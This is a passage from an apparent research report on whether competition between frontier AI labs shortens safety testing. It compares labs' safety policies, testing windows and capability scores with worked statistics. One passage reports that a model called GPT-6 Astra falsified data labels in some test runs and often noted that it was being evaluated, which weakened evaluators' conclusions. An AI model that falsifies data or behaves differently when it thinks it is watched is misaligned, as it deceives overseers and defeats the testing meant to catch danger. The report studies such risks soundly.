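| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, though Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The first promise resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where only a large lead allows full precautions. That promise will not apply if the leading labs stay as close as they were in the summer of 2026.

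The first two promises also cover only highly capable models. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's October estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier comes close to the second test. But the policy's baseline is the fastest extended period of progress without significant help from AI, so METR's figure is not enough to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

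Version 3.0 does require Anthropic to explain its decision if it goes ahead partly because other companies' systems would pose the risk anyway. If industry-wide risk is also high, its published risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and describe how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument about other companies' systems plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. Researchers could look for such comparisons in Anthropic's risk reports.

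Anthropic (2026) said it made the change mainly because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the think tank RAND described the highest standard of protection against the theft of model weights as "currently not possible."

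Anthropic emphasized competition more in its statements to the press. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation were reasons for the decision. Semafor cites an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Even without close competition, though, Anthropic might have dropped the pledge because the requirements were difficult to meet.

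Anthropic's main worry is that a careful lab might pause while less careful ones continue and set the pace for the industry. Anthropic wrote in the July version that this situation "has not yet arisen." This means it dropped its pledge to pause before it had to make that choice. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but many readers had understood the pledge as unconditional.

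### Google DeepMind's broader condition

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about how its commitments depend on rivals. In the 2025 version, the company called frontier AI safety a public good and warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do little for society if only one lab has them.

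This warning has no specific trigger and, unlike OpenAI's clause, does not require Google DeepMind to announce a change or stay stricter than its rivals. The company is not known to have acted on the warning, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it had.

Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework in September 2025 to describe its risk assessments in more detail, including explicit decisions about which risks are acceptable. In April 2026, it added new capability levels to track in some areas. These changes could make its assessments more thorough, but they do not address the concern about acting alone. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

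### Does stopping alone reduce the risk?

The labs' argument is most persuasive for misuse. If one company's public model will help anyone plan a cyberattack, strict safeguards on another company's equally capable model would prevent few attacks, because attackers could use the first model instead. The safeguards would prevent more attacks if the second model were better, because attackers would then have a reason to switch to it.

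The same reasoning is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each lab that cuts its precautions can add another chance of disaster, even if another lab already has a dangerous model. Yet OpenAI's clause covers self-improving AI as well as weapons and hacking. The clause's condition on overall risk should prevent OpenAI from cutting precautions in a way that adds a serious new hazard, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

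If many labs adopted such clauses, standards could also fall across the industry. Suppose three equally capable models block 95, 90 and 40 percent of dangerous requests. The first two labs could each argue that attackers will use the third model anyway, and lower their rates to 41 percent while still being stricter than the third. This resembles Polborn's model, in which no player gains from being more careful than the most reckless one.

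Anthropic's second and third promises could have the opposite effect, because better safeguards at other labs would oblige Anthropic to improve its own. But the second promise depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive lab could keep it from applying even if all the others were careful.

Critics see the February change mainly as a loss of restraint. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to releasing models and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable. He credits the company for admitting this openly and before a release forced it to.

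Anthropic's own account partly supports the critics. The company found that the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, mainly against help with chemical and biological weapons, were feasible at a reasonable cost. It also credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. So a unilateral commitment improved safeguards at Anthropic and apparently influenced two rivals. Anthropic replies that future safeguards may be far more expensive or require government help, and the earlier success doesn't show whether that is so.

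### Moves toward slowing down

The positions Anthropic and OpenAI took on the pace of AI development in June 2026 do not commit either lab to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic endorsed a pause only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued the same week that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

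That autumn, Dario Amodei went further in his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. He also called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that the work with them had begun.

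His second essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its successors, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, which is a step toward the speed limits. It could still release the new model to the public during that time.

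Amodei still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that a leading lab can start a "Race to the Top," in which competitors copy its good practices to attract employees and customers. He has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies usually became more interested in those practices afterward. But he acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

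Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a poor trade because even Anthropic's standards seem to him far too low for superintelligence. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a second-place lab can also influence its rivals. One of his section headings reads "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace," so support for slowing down extends beyond Anthropic. But under OpenAI's June position, governments would have to set the pace.

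The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, applies the same terms to several rivals at once. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole system.

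Because all five main American labs signed, none would fall behind the others by paying for these checks. But the Accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. None of the four layers of control sets a minimum testing time, and Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed under the Accord.

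The table compares what each policy or promise requires around a release.

| Policy or promise | Main requirement | How rivals affect it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Sufficient safeguards before a High model's deployment | OpenAI may lower the requirement if a rival is less careful |
| Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 | A published discussion of how a significantly more capable public model changes the latest risk report | A duty to delay highly capable models applies only with a clear lead or careful rivals |
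| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Safeguards and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Adoption may depend on other labs |
| Anthropic's autumn commitments | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait before a model helps build its successors | No condition in the commitments themselves |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight | No exception for careless rivals in the four layers |

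### When policies and practice diverge

A company can rewrite a voluntary policy much faster than it can build a safeguard. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Many of the changes were clarifications or added oversight, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of how much the policy has weakened.

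Some revisions did relax a requirement that Anthropic had found difficult. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it extended the three-month interval between evaluations to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not call for it. Anthropic did not mention competitors in either explanation, so these changes are weak evidence that it was responding to them.

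SB 53 makes some promises harder to ignore because it requires the developers it covers to follow their published frameworks. But OpenAI and Anthropic both use separate documents for their legal obligations. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law, and Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A lab might therefore weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document it uses to comply with the law.

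A lab can also become more cautious about releases while weakening its written commitments. Six weeks after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. A researcher who coded only the policy would record less caution that spring and miss the more cautious release decision.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, OpenAI was running new monitoring that added about 20 percent to its computing costs. Whether or not the team was disbanded, that expense is better evidence of caution than a promise.

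In a comparison of policy texts, a lab that publishes when it might lower its safeguards can look less committed to safety than a lab that doesn't. OpenAI has published such conditions and promised to announce any reduction. A lab that has published no conditions could make the same decision privately.

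## Do the indicators worsen when the labs are close?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI labs release models less carefully when their rivals are close. The nearest work is theoretical. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, uses no release data, and neither do Choi and colleagues or Gan.

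Existing empirical work measures either how close the labs are or how carefully they release models, but not both. Epoch AI measures how long each leading model stays on top but not how long its lab tested it, while miclchen collects testing windows without capability scores. Simula's review compares Anthropic's June 2026 system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but it assesses transparency, not competition.

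The calculation below uses public figures to join the two halves. It is an illustration, because it covers only 11 releases and the evaluators did not all count their days the same way.

### Eleven releases with both figures

All scores come from the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index. The new model's lead is its score minus that of the best model any rival had released by the day before the launch. The lead the day before is the score of the lab's own best public model at that time minus that of the same rival model. A minus sign means the lab was behind.

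| Model | Release | ECI | Best rival (ECI) | New model's lead | Lead the day before | Access window in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 128.8 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | +2.3 | +1.1 | About 75 |
| o1-preview | Sep 12, 2024 | 135.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | +5.8 | −1.0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 24, 2025 | 141.8 | o1 (142.7) | −0.9 | −8.4 | About 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 27, 2025 | 137.6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | −4.2 | +0.9 | 7 |
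| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | +2.4 | −2.0 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | 150.0 | Grok 4 (146.9) | +3.1 | +0.6 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | 146.9 | GPT-5 (150.0) | −3.1 | −5.6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | −3.1 | −6.1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 155.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | −0.1 | −5.1 | 3 (working days) |
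| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | 158.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 (155.9) | +2.7 | +2.6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 9, 2026 | 161.1 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | −1.4 | −0.8 | 36 |

Both leads are reasonable measures of closeness. A lab knows roughly how good its unreleased model is, so the new model's lead is close to the lead the lab expects to have after launching. The lead the day before launch shows where the lab stands with customers while it is running the tests. The two can differ widely. For example, Anthropic was more than five points behind before it launched Opus 4.6 and almost level afterwards.

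Some releases have only one of the two figures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a published window but no score in this edition, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out too late to be included in it. Mythos 5.1's window at UK AISI was zero. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that this caused concern in Whitehall. That zero is better treated as missing because of the American request to withhold models. The table also omits Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose labs gave only ranges and did not name the testers.

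### The rank correlation, step by step

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Using ranks prevents GPT-4o's 75 days from dominating the result. If labs cut outside testing when rivals are close, smaller gaps should go with shorter testing windows, so the correlation should be positive.

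The first calculation uses the five releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and doesn't account for which lab was ahead. Tied releases each get the average of their ranks. For each release, the table shows both of its ranks minus the average rank of 3, and the product of the two differences.

| Release | Gap | Gap rank | Minus 3 | Window | Window rank | Minus 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
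| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 2 | −1 | 8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.1 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 3.1 | 4 | 1 | 28 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The products add up to 5. The squares of the two "minus 3" columns add up to 8 and 9.5, so the correlation is 5/√(8 × 9.5), or 0.57. This is in the predicted direction, but randomly assigning the five windows to the five models would produce a correlation at least this high 20 percent of the time.

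The result also depends on tiny differences in the scores. With the mid-2026 scores, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on July 8, the gaps are 2.3 points for GPT-5.5, 2.9 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Sonnet 4.5, 3.8 for Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for Opus 4.6. The correlation is then 0.36, which random dealing would match or exceed 32 percent of the time, although none of the scores involved changed by more than 0.6 points between the mid-2026 and September editions. Using the September scores to two decimal places makes Sonnet 4.5's gap 0.02 points smaller than the two it was tied with, which raises the correlation to 0.76.

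The correlation changes sign if the testing windows are all measured the same way. The windows for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 count days of testing, while those for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 run from first access to release. If all five run from the first known outside access to release, Opus 4.5 has 11 days, Opus 4.6 has 12 and GPT-5.5 has 21. The correlation is then −0.22, so the labs tended to give outsiders slightly more time when the gap was small.

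The next table repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices. Except where noted, it uses the September scores, the new model's gap and the windows in the first table.

| Releases | Change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | None | 0.57 |
| Same five | Mid-2026 scores | 0.36 |
| Same five | All windows run from first outside access to release | −0.22 |
| Same five | Gap the day before | −0.46 |
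| Same five plus GPT-5.6 | None (36 days to general release) | 0.15 |
| Same five plus GPT-5.6 | 23 days to the June preview | 0.65 |
| All eleven | None | −0.15 |
| All eleven | Gap the day before | −0.42 |
| Four Anthropic models | None | 0.83 |
| Four OpenAI models tested by METR | None | −0.80 |

GPT-5.6 has such a large effect because its preview began while Fable 5 was offline. Its best available rival that day was Claude Opus 4.8, which it beat by 3.3 points. By general release, Fable 5 was back and GPT-5.6 was 1.4 points behind it. GPT-5.6 therefore counts as a clear leader with 23 days of outside testing if we use the preview date, or as a close second with 36 days if we use the general release date.

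The gap the day before a release is arguably the better measure of competitive pressure, and outside testers had more time when that gap was small, the opposite of what was predicted. In six of the 11 releases, the gap was under 2.5 points, or about two months of recent progress. The median testing window was 24.5 days for those six and seven days for the other five. But OpenAI made all six of those models, and Anthropic made four of the other five, so the comparison may show only that OpenAI gave its outside testers more time than Anthropic did.

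This version of the calculation can include Astra because it uses only the scores of older models. OpenAI's best public model was 0.8 points behind Fable 5 just before Astra's launch, and Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days. Adding Astra weakens the correlation from −0.42 to −0.21. The true gap may have been larger, because the more recent Claude Fable 5.1 has no score in this edition.

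### Who was ahead, and comparisons within one lab

If trailing labs rush to catch up while leaders take their time, windows should lengthen with the new model's lead, counting deficits as negative. The correlation with this signed lead is 0.55 for the five releases and 0.11 for all eleven. As before, the higher figure could reflect differences between the labs, because both models that led among the five are OpenAI's and all three that trailed are Anthropic's.

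Comparing models from the same lab avoids this problem. Among Anthropic's four models, Opus 4.6 had both the smallest gap and the shortest window, while Opus 4.5 shared the largest gap and had the longest window. The correlation between gap and window is 0.83, or 0.63 using the gap the day before. This is the best support for the prediction in these data. However, matching gaps to windows at random would produce a correlation of 0.83 or higher one time in six, and most of the pattern comes from UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6. CAISI, the American body, had one week with each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so its window did not shrink.

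OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern, as METR had more time to test the two whose rivals were closer. It tested o1-preview for six days when the gap was 5.8 points, GPT-4.5 for seven days at 4.2 points, o3 for 21 days at 2.4 points and GPT-5 for up to 28 days at 3.1 points. The correlation between gap and testing time is −0.80, and it is a cleaner comparison than most because it involves only one lab and one evaluator. But it is statistically no stronger than Anthropic's, since randomly assigning the testing times to the models would produce a correlation at least this negative one time in six.

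### How many releases a real test would need

Suppose the true correlation were 0.4, a moderate link. A standard approximation gives the number of releases a study would need to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it:

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/artanh(0.4))²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a link in either direction when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. Artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, stretches the correlation scale so that the sampling error is about the same everywhere on it. Since artanh(0.4) is 0.424, the fraction is about 6.6 and its square about 43.7. Adding 3 and rounding up gives 47 releases. A common correction for rank correlations raises this to about 50.

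The negative results above are poor evidence that closeness has no effect, because the samples are small. With 11 releases, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 is about 22 percent. With five, only a perfect match between the two rankings would be significant at the 5 percent level. Gan's values suggest the true correlation could be weaker than 0.4, and detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194 releases.

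The sample is small more because labs don't always publish access windows than because they release few models. The 11 releases span 26 months, and at that rate another 36 would take about seven years. But OpenAI and Anthropic together released new models on 13 dates between January and August 2026. If they published an access window each time, they would add 36 observations in less than two years. This estimate treats each release as separate evidence, which is doubtful when a lab launches a model and its update a few weeks apart under the same contract with the same testers.

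### GPT-4's long lead

The contrast between GPT-4 and its successors looks like much stronger evidence. GPT-4 had about six months of safety work before its release and then led the index for 352 days. Later leaders have stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and according to the Financial Times, some of o3's testers had only days to test it.

Some testers were still reporting shorter testing periods in July 2026, when the top two labs were within a point or so of each other. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. Several testers often had to share one access point with a usage cap, which also limited how much they could do each day. Axios blames the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, also pointed to the evaluators' dependence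 on voluntary access, which means they have to stay on the labs' "good side."

These reports fit the prediction, but the timing of GPT-4's lead fits it less neatly. The model's year at the top came after the testing, and OpenAI could not have known how long it would last. The index also cannot show how close rivals were during the tests, because the September edition starts with models from 2023. The best rival it lists on release day is Meta's LLaMA-65B, 16.5 points behind, but it would omit any stronger model from 2022.

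A better test would be how OpenAI behaved once it knew it was far ahead. It released an updated GPT-4 in June 2023 and then GPT-4 Turbo, while the original GPT-4 was still the leading model. miclchen's compilation has no access window for either release.

Testing windows also didn't shrink steadily as leads shrank. Outside testers had about two and a half months with GPT-4o, although OpenAI was only 1.1 points ahead the day before the model's release. Four months later, METR had six days with o1-preview, which beat every rival's model by at least 5.8 points. If labs gave testers more time when they expected a large lead, o1-preview should have had one of the longest windows in the table.

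GPT-4's lead counts as one observation, however long it lasted, because OpenAI decided only once, before the launch, how long to test the model. A researcher who recorded the lead and the testing time every month would get about 12 rows for GPT-4, all with the same testing time. Treating those rows as independent would make the estimate look about 3.5 times as precise (the square root of 12) without adding any information about how OpenAI decides how long to test. Comparing the GPT-4 era with everything since has the same problem, because the GPT-4 era includes only one testing decision. Anything else that was different about OpenAI in 2022 and early 2023 could explain any difference equally well.

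### Where the indicators disagree

The data on documentation lags and restricted stages cover a somewhat different set of releases. The table compares them with the same two leads. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Release | Lead the day before | New model's lead | Outside access | Documentation lag | Restricted stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | −6.5 | +2.0 | Over 3 weeks | 22 days | None known |
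| GPT-4.1, Apr 2025 | −2.0 | −7.1 | – | No card | None known |
| o3, Apr 2025 | −2.0 | +2.4 | 3 weeks | At most 1 day | None known |
| Grok 4, Jul 2025 | −6.5 | −0.6 | Over 5 weeks | At least 34 days | None known |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Jun 2026 | −4.0 | −5.8 | – | 0 days | None known |
| GPT-5.6, Jul 2026 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 36 days | 13 days from preview to main card | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | −0.8 | – | 3 days | 0 days | 1 day |

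Google and xAI published the two late cards of 2025. Both labs were 6.5 points behind the best rival the day before they launched, which suggests that distant labs were the slowest to publish. However, their new models were within two points of the best rival, which would suggest that close labs were the slowest. Neither gap explains why OpenAI published a card for o3 but none for GPT-4.1 that April.

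The 2026 lags between a model's release and its card provide little evidence about competition. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30 and dated its card the same day, when its best available model was four points behind OpenAI's. Astra also had its card on launch day, when the gap was 0.8 points. California's law would have required a report from both labs at launch regardless of the gap.

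Restricted stages seem to fit the prediction better, at least where the lab made the decision. Anthropic, 3.6 points behind, kept Mythos Preview from the public for 63 days until it had a version with filters. OpenAI, 0.8 points behind, opened Astra to its first ordinary subscribers after one day. But these are only two releases, by different companies, and the day count leaves out the safety tests OpenAI added before Astra's launch and the functions it withheld afterwards.

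Astra also shows how far the indicators can diverge for a single model. Its card was on time and unusually detailed, but Apollo could see the model's reasoning and had fast access for only two of its three days of testing. OpenAI's card reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41 percent of Apollo's samples at one of the highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. Given this awareness and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

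### Why a single caution score would mislead

Averaging the indicators into one score per release and comparing that score with the gap would be misleading, as Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Astra show. In this example, the most cautious of the four releases on each indicator gets 4 points and the least cautious gets 1, and o3's documentation lag counts as one day.

| Release | Outside access | Documentation | Average |
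|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

All four releases get the same average score because the two indicators rank them in exactly opposite orders. A study using this score would find no difference in caution, even though the access windows range from three days to over five weeks. Unequal weights would not solve the problem. If access counted twice as much as documentation, Grok 4 would look the most careful and Astra the least, but the order would reverse if documentation counted twice as much as access.

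The average also makes sense only if one precaution can replace another. An early system card does not give Apollo time to build more realistic tests, and five weeks of outside testing is of little use to the public if the lab does not publish the results.

A combined score also needs a rule for missing figures. If it averages only published figures, a lab can improve its score by keeping a short access window secret. If it counts missing figures as zero, it penalizes labs whose evaluators had plenty of time but never published their dates.

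## What else could explain the pattern

Even a strong correlation between close rivals and low caution would not show that competition makes labs less careful. A third factor may affect both the gap between labs and their caution, or a lab's caution may change the gap.

A confounder can make releases look less careful when rivals are close, which would resemble a race effect, or more careful, which would mask one. Several of the seven confounders below can do either, depending on which lab is ahead.

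### Seven confounders

The pattern could also come from changes over time that are unrelated to racing. Since GPT-4's long lead, rivals have caught up, and the labs have grown into large businesses that release models often. If that growth alone shortened waiting times, waits would still be shorter when rivals were closer, which would look like a race effect. For example, GovAI found that delays and non-releases in Europe generally became less common over the years. It suggests explanations that don't require a close rival: the companies had developed mature compliance departments and stronger reasons to sell everywhere, and regulators had clarified how data protection law applies.

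Differences in how dangerous models are can bias the comparison in either direction. Labs have reason to test dangerous models for longer, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. When a leader pulls further ahead, its new model is likely to be more dangerous, so the lab may test it for longer for that reason alone. This would look like a race effect because its rivals are also further behind. When a trailing lab catches up, its new model is its most dangerous yet, and extra testing for that reason can hide a tendency to rush when rivals are close. This may have happened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI delayed it for extra tests because of its possible cyberattack capability, although OpenAI's best public model was only 0.8 points behind Anthropic's. OpenAI might have delayed it for longer if no rival had been close.

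The size of the improvement over the lab's previous model also matters, because a small update to a dangerous model may need few new tests. In Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, o1-preview was 6.7 points above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 was only 0.2 points above GPT-5.3 Codex. A large improvement gives a lab more to test. If the lab is already ahead, the improvement also widens its lead, so the extra testing can look like a result of having distant rivals. If the lab is behind, the improvement narrows the gap, and the extra testing can hide a race effect. When improvements are small, labs can reuse earlier tests. In the o3-mini system card, for example, OpenAI (2025) kept the outside red-teaming results from a near-final checkpoint because the released version had only small improvements in post-training. Reusing those results would have saved time regardless of what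 rivals were doing.

Automated testing usually produces the same pattern as a race effect, because it let labs run the same tests in fewer days during the years when rivals caught up. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), for example, describes how OpenAI tested deep research on the hardest examples that people had found while attacking o3-mini, and turned red-teamers' conversations about risky advice into an automated test. But if a lab automated its tests because a rival was close, automation is one way competition shortens testing, and a study that controlled for it would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

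Lasting differences between labs in products, culture and legal exposure could also explain the pattern. According to GovAI, Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, compared with 11 percent for all four companies. Meta was also far from the frontier for part of that period. Its Llama 4 Maverick came out 12 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on Epoch AI's scores. GovAI attributes most of the delays in its data to regulation, and a lab's trouble with data protection law may not depend on its distance from OpenAI. Comparing Meta with the others could therefore make it look as if labs take more time because they are far from the frontier, even if the delays had legal causes.

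Laws and government requests can hide a race effect by adding precautions during a close race, as SB 53 did for safety documents. They can also change the gap between labs, as the June 2026 export controls did by taking Anthropic's best model offline. A law does not always start to matter on its official date. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed releases, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of its data and were not enforceable until August 2026.

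Finally, labs choose what to disclose. Outside access is at the developer's discretion and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that in their written policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

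METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations done in partnership with companies between March 2023 and September 2026, all of OpenAI or Anthropic models. xAI has also given METR access, but none of the 12 evaluations was of a Grok model.

If labs don't publish their short evaluation windows, the published data tend to hide a race effect. Suppose a lab gives evaluators 4 and 16 days for two models when rivals are close, and 12 and 24 days for two other models when rivals are distant. The averages are 10 and 18 days. If the lab publishes only windows longer than 10 days, the published averages are 16 and 18 days, and the difference shrinks from eight days to two.

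### When caution changes the gap

Reverse causation could explain the pattern even without a third factor, because when a lab chooses to release a model affects how close the labs appear to be.

Suppose lab A's best public model scores 150 and lab B's scores 146. On July 1, B finishes a model that will score 149. If B tests it for 10 days, it launches on July 11, and if B tests it for 60 days, it launches on August 30. A researcher who measures the gap on July 31 will find one point if B tested for 10 days and four points if B is still testing. Short testing therefore coincides with a small gap even if B paid no attention to A.

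Measuring the gap on the day before B's launch solves this problem, because the gap is four points in both cases. Earlier launches still affect it, though. A lab that rushed its last three models will probably be closer to the frontier before its fourth than if it had not rushed them.

When a leading lab holds back its best model, the public gap is smaller than the real one. In early 2025, OpenAI had announced o3 but not released it, and its public lead over Anthropic fell below one point. A long wait then coincided with a small public gap, which would hide a race effect. If a trailing lab holds back its best model, the public gap is larger than the real one. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, which made OpenAI's lead look larger than it was, so a careful decision coincided with a wide public gap.

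Researchers cannot fully correct for this with public scores. Google DeepMind described an "AI co-mathematician" in May 2026, which Epoch AI lists as unreleased and without a score on the general index. Google DeepMind knows what the system can do, and its rivals may have some idea, but the measured gap does not include it.

### The regression, and how it can find an effect that is not there

A regression could remove some of these influences. The simplest useful version is:

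Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βCᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is a measure of caution, such as days of testing, for a release by lab i in period t. C is closeness, defined as the negative of the capability gap, so it rises toward zero as a rival approaches. The lab effect, α, accounts for whatever stays constant about a lab, and the time effect, λ, accounts for whatever changes for all labs at once. The error term, ε, is everything else. If β is −2, a lab tests for two fewer days for each point the gap narrows. Race models of the kind Armstrong and colleagues proposed predict a negative β.

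Leaving out a relevant variable biases β. Suppose that caution really depends on closeness and on time, T, so that Y = βC + γT + ε, with ε unrelated to closeness. A researcher who regresses Y on closeness alone will get, on average:

Cov(C, Y)/Var(C) = β + γ × Cov(C, T)/Var(C)

The second term, the omitted-variable bias, is the effect of time on caution (γ) multiplied by the slope from a regression of time on closeness. The bias is zero if time doesn't affect caution or isn't correlated with closeness.

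In the following invented example, better automation shortens testing by 10 days every half-year and rivals have no influence, so the true β is zero.

| Half-year | Gap in points | Closeness | Days of testing | Closeness with its trend removed | Testing with its trend removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −9 | 50 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | 40 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | −6 | 30 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 20 | −0.7 | 0 |
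| 5 | 1 | −1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |

Cov(C, T)/Var(C) can be calculated from how far each value of closeness and time is from its average. The products of these differences add up to 17 and the squared differences for closeness add up to 34, so the ratio is 0.5. With γ at −10, the bias is −10 × 0.5, or −5. The researcher would conclude that each point of closeness shortens testing by five days. The correlation between closeness and days of testing is −0.92, which is significant at the 5 percent level in a standard test, even with only five observations.

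The changes from one half-year to the next show the mistake. Testing time falls by 10 days both when the gap narrows by four points and when it widens by one. A regression that includes time uses only the last two columns, and the estimated effect of the gap is zero.

Controlling for time can hide a real race effect. If competition grew across the whole industry and made every lab test less, the time effects would absorb that change too. The problem is worse if closeness is measured as the gap between the top two labs. That gap is the same for every lab in a given month, so monthly time effects would absorb all of its variation. Closeness therefore has to be measured separately for each lab, as its gap to its best rival.

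Removing the trend also makes errors in the capability scores matter more. In the example, it leaves only 15 percent of the variation in closeness. Grok 4's interval in the September 2026 edition of the index implies a typical error of about one point. In a large sample with the same spread as the example, errors of that size would shrink the estimate of a true effect by about an eighth before the trend is removed and by about half afterward.

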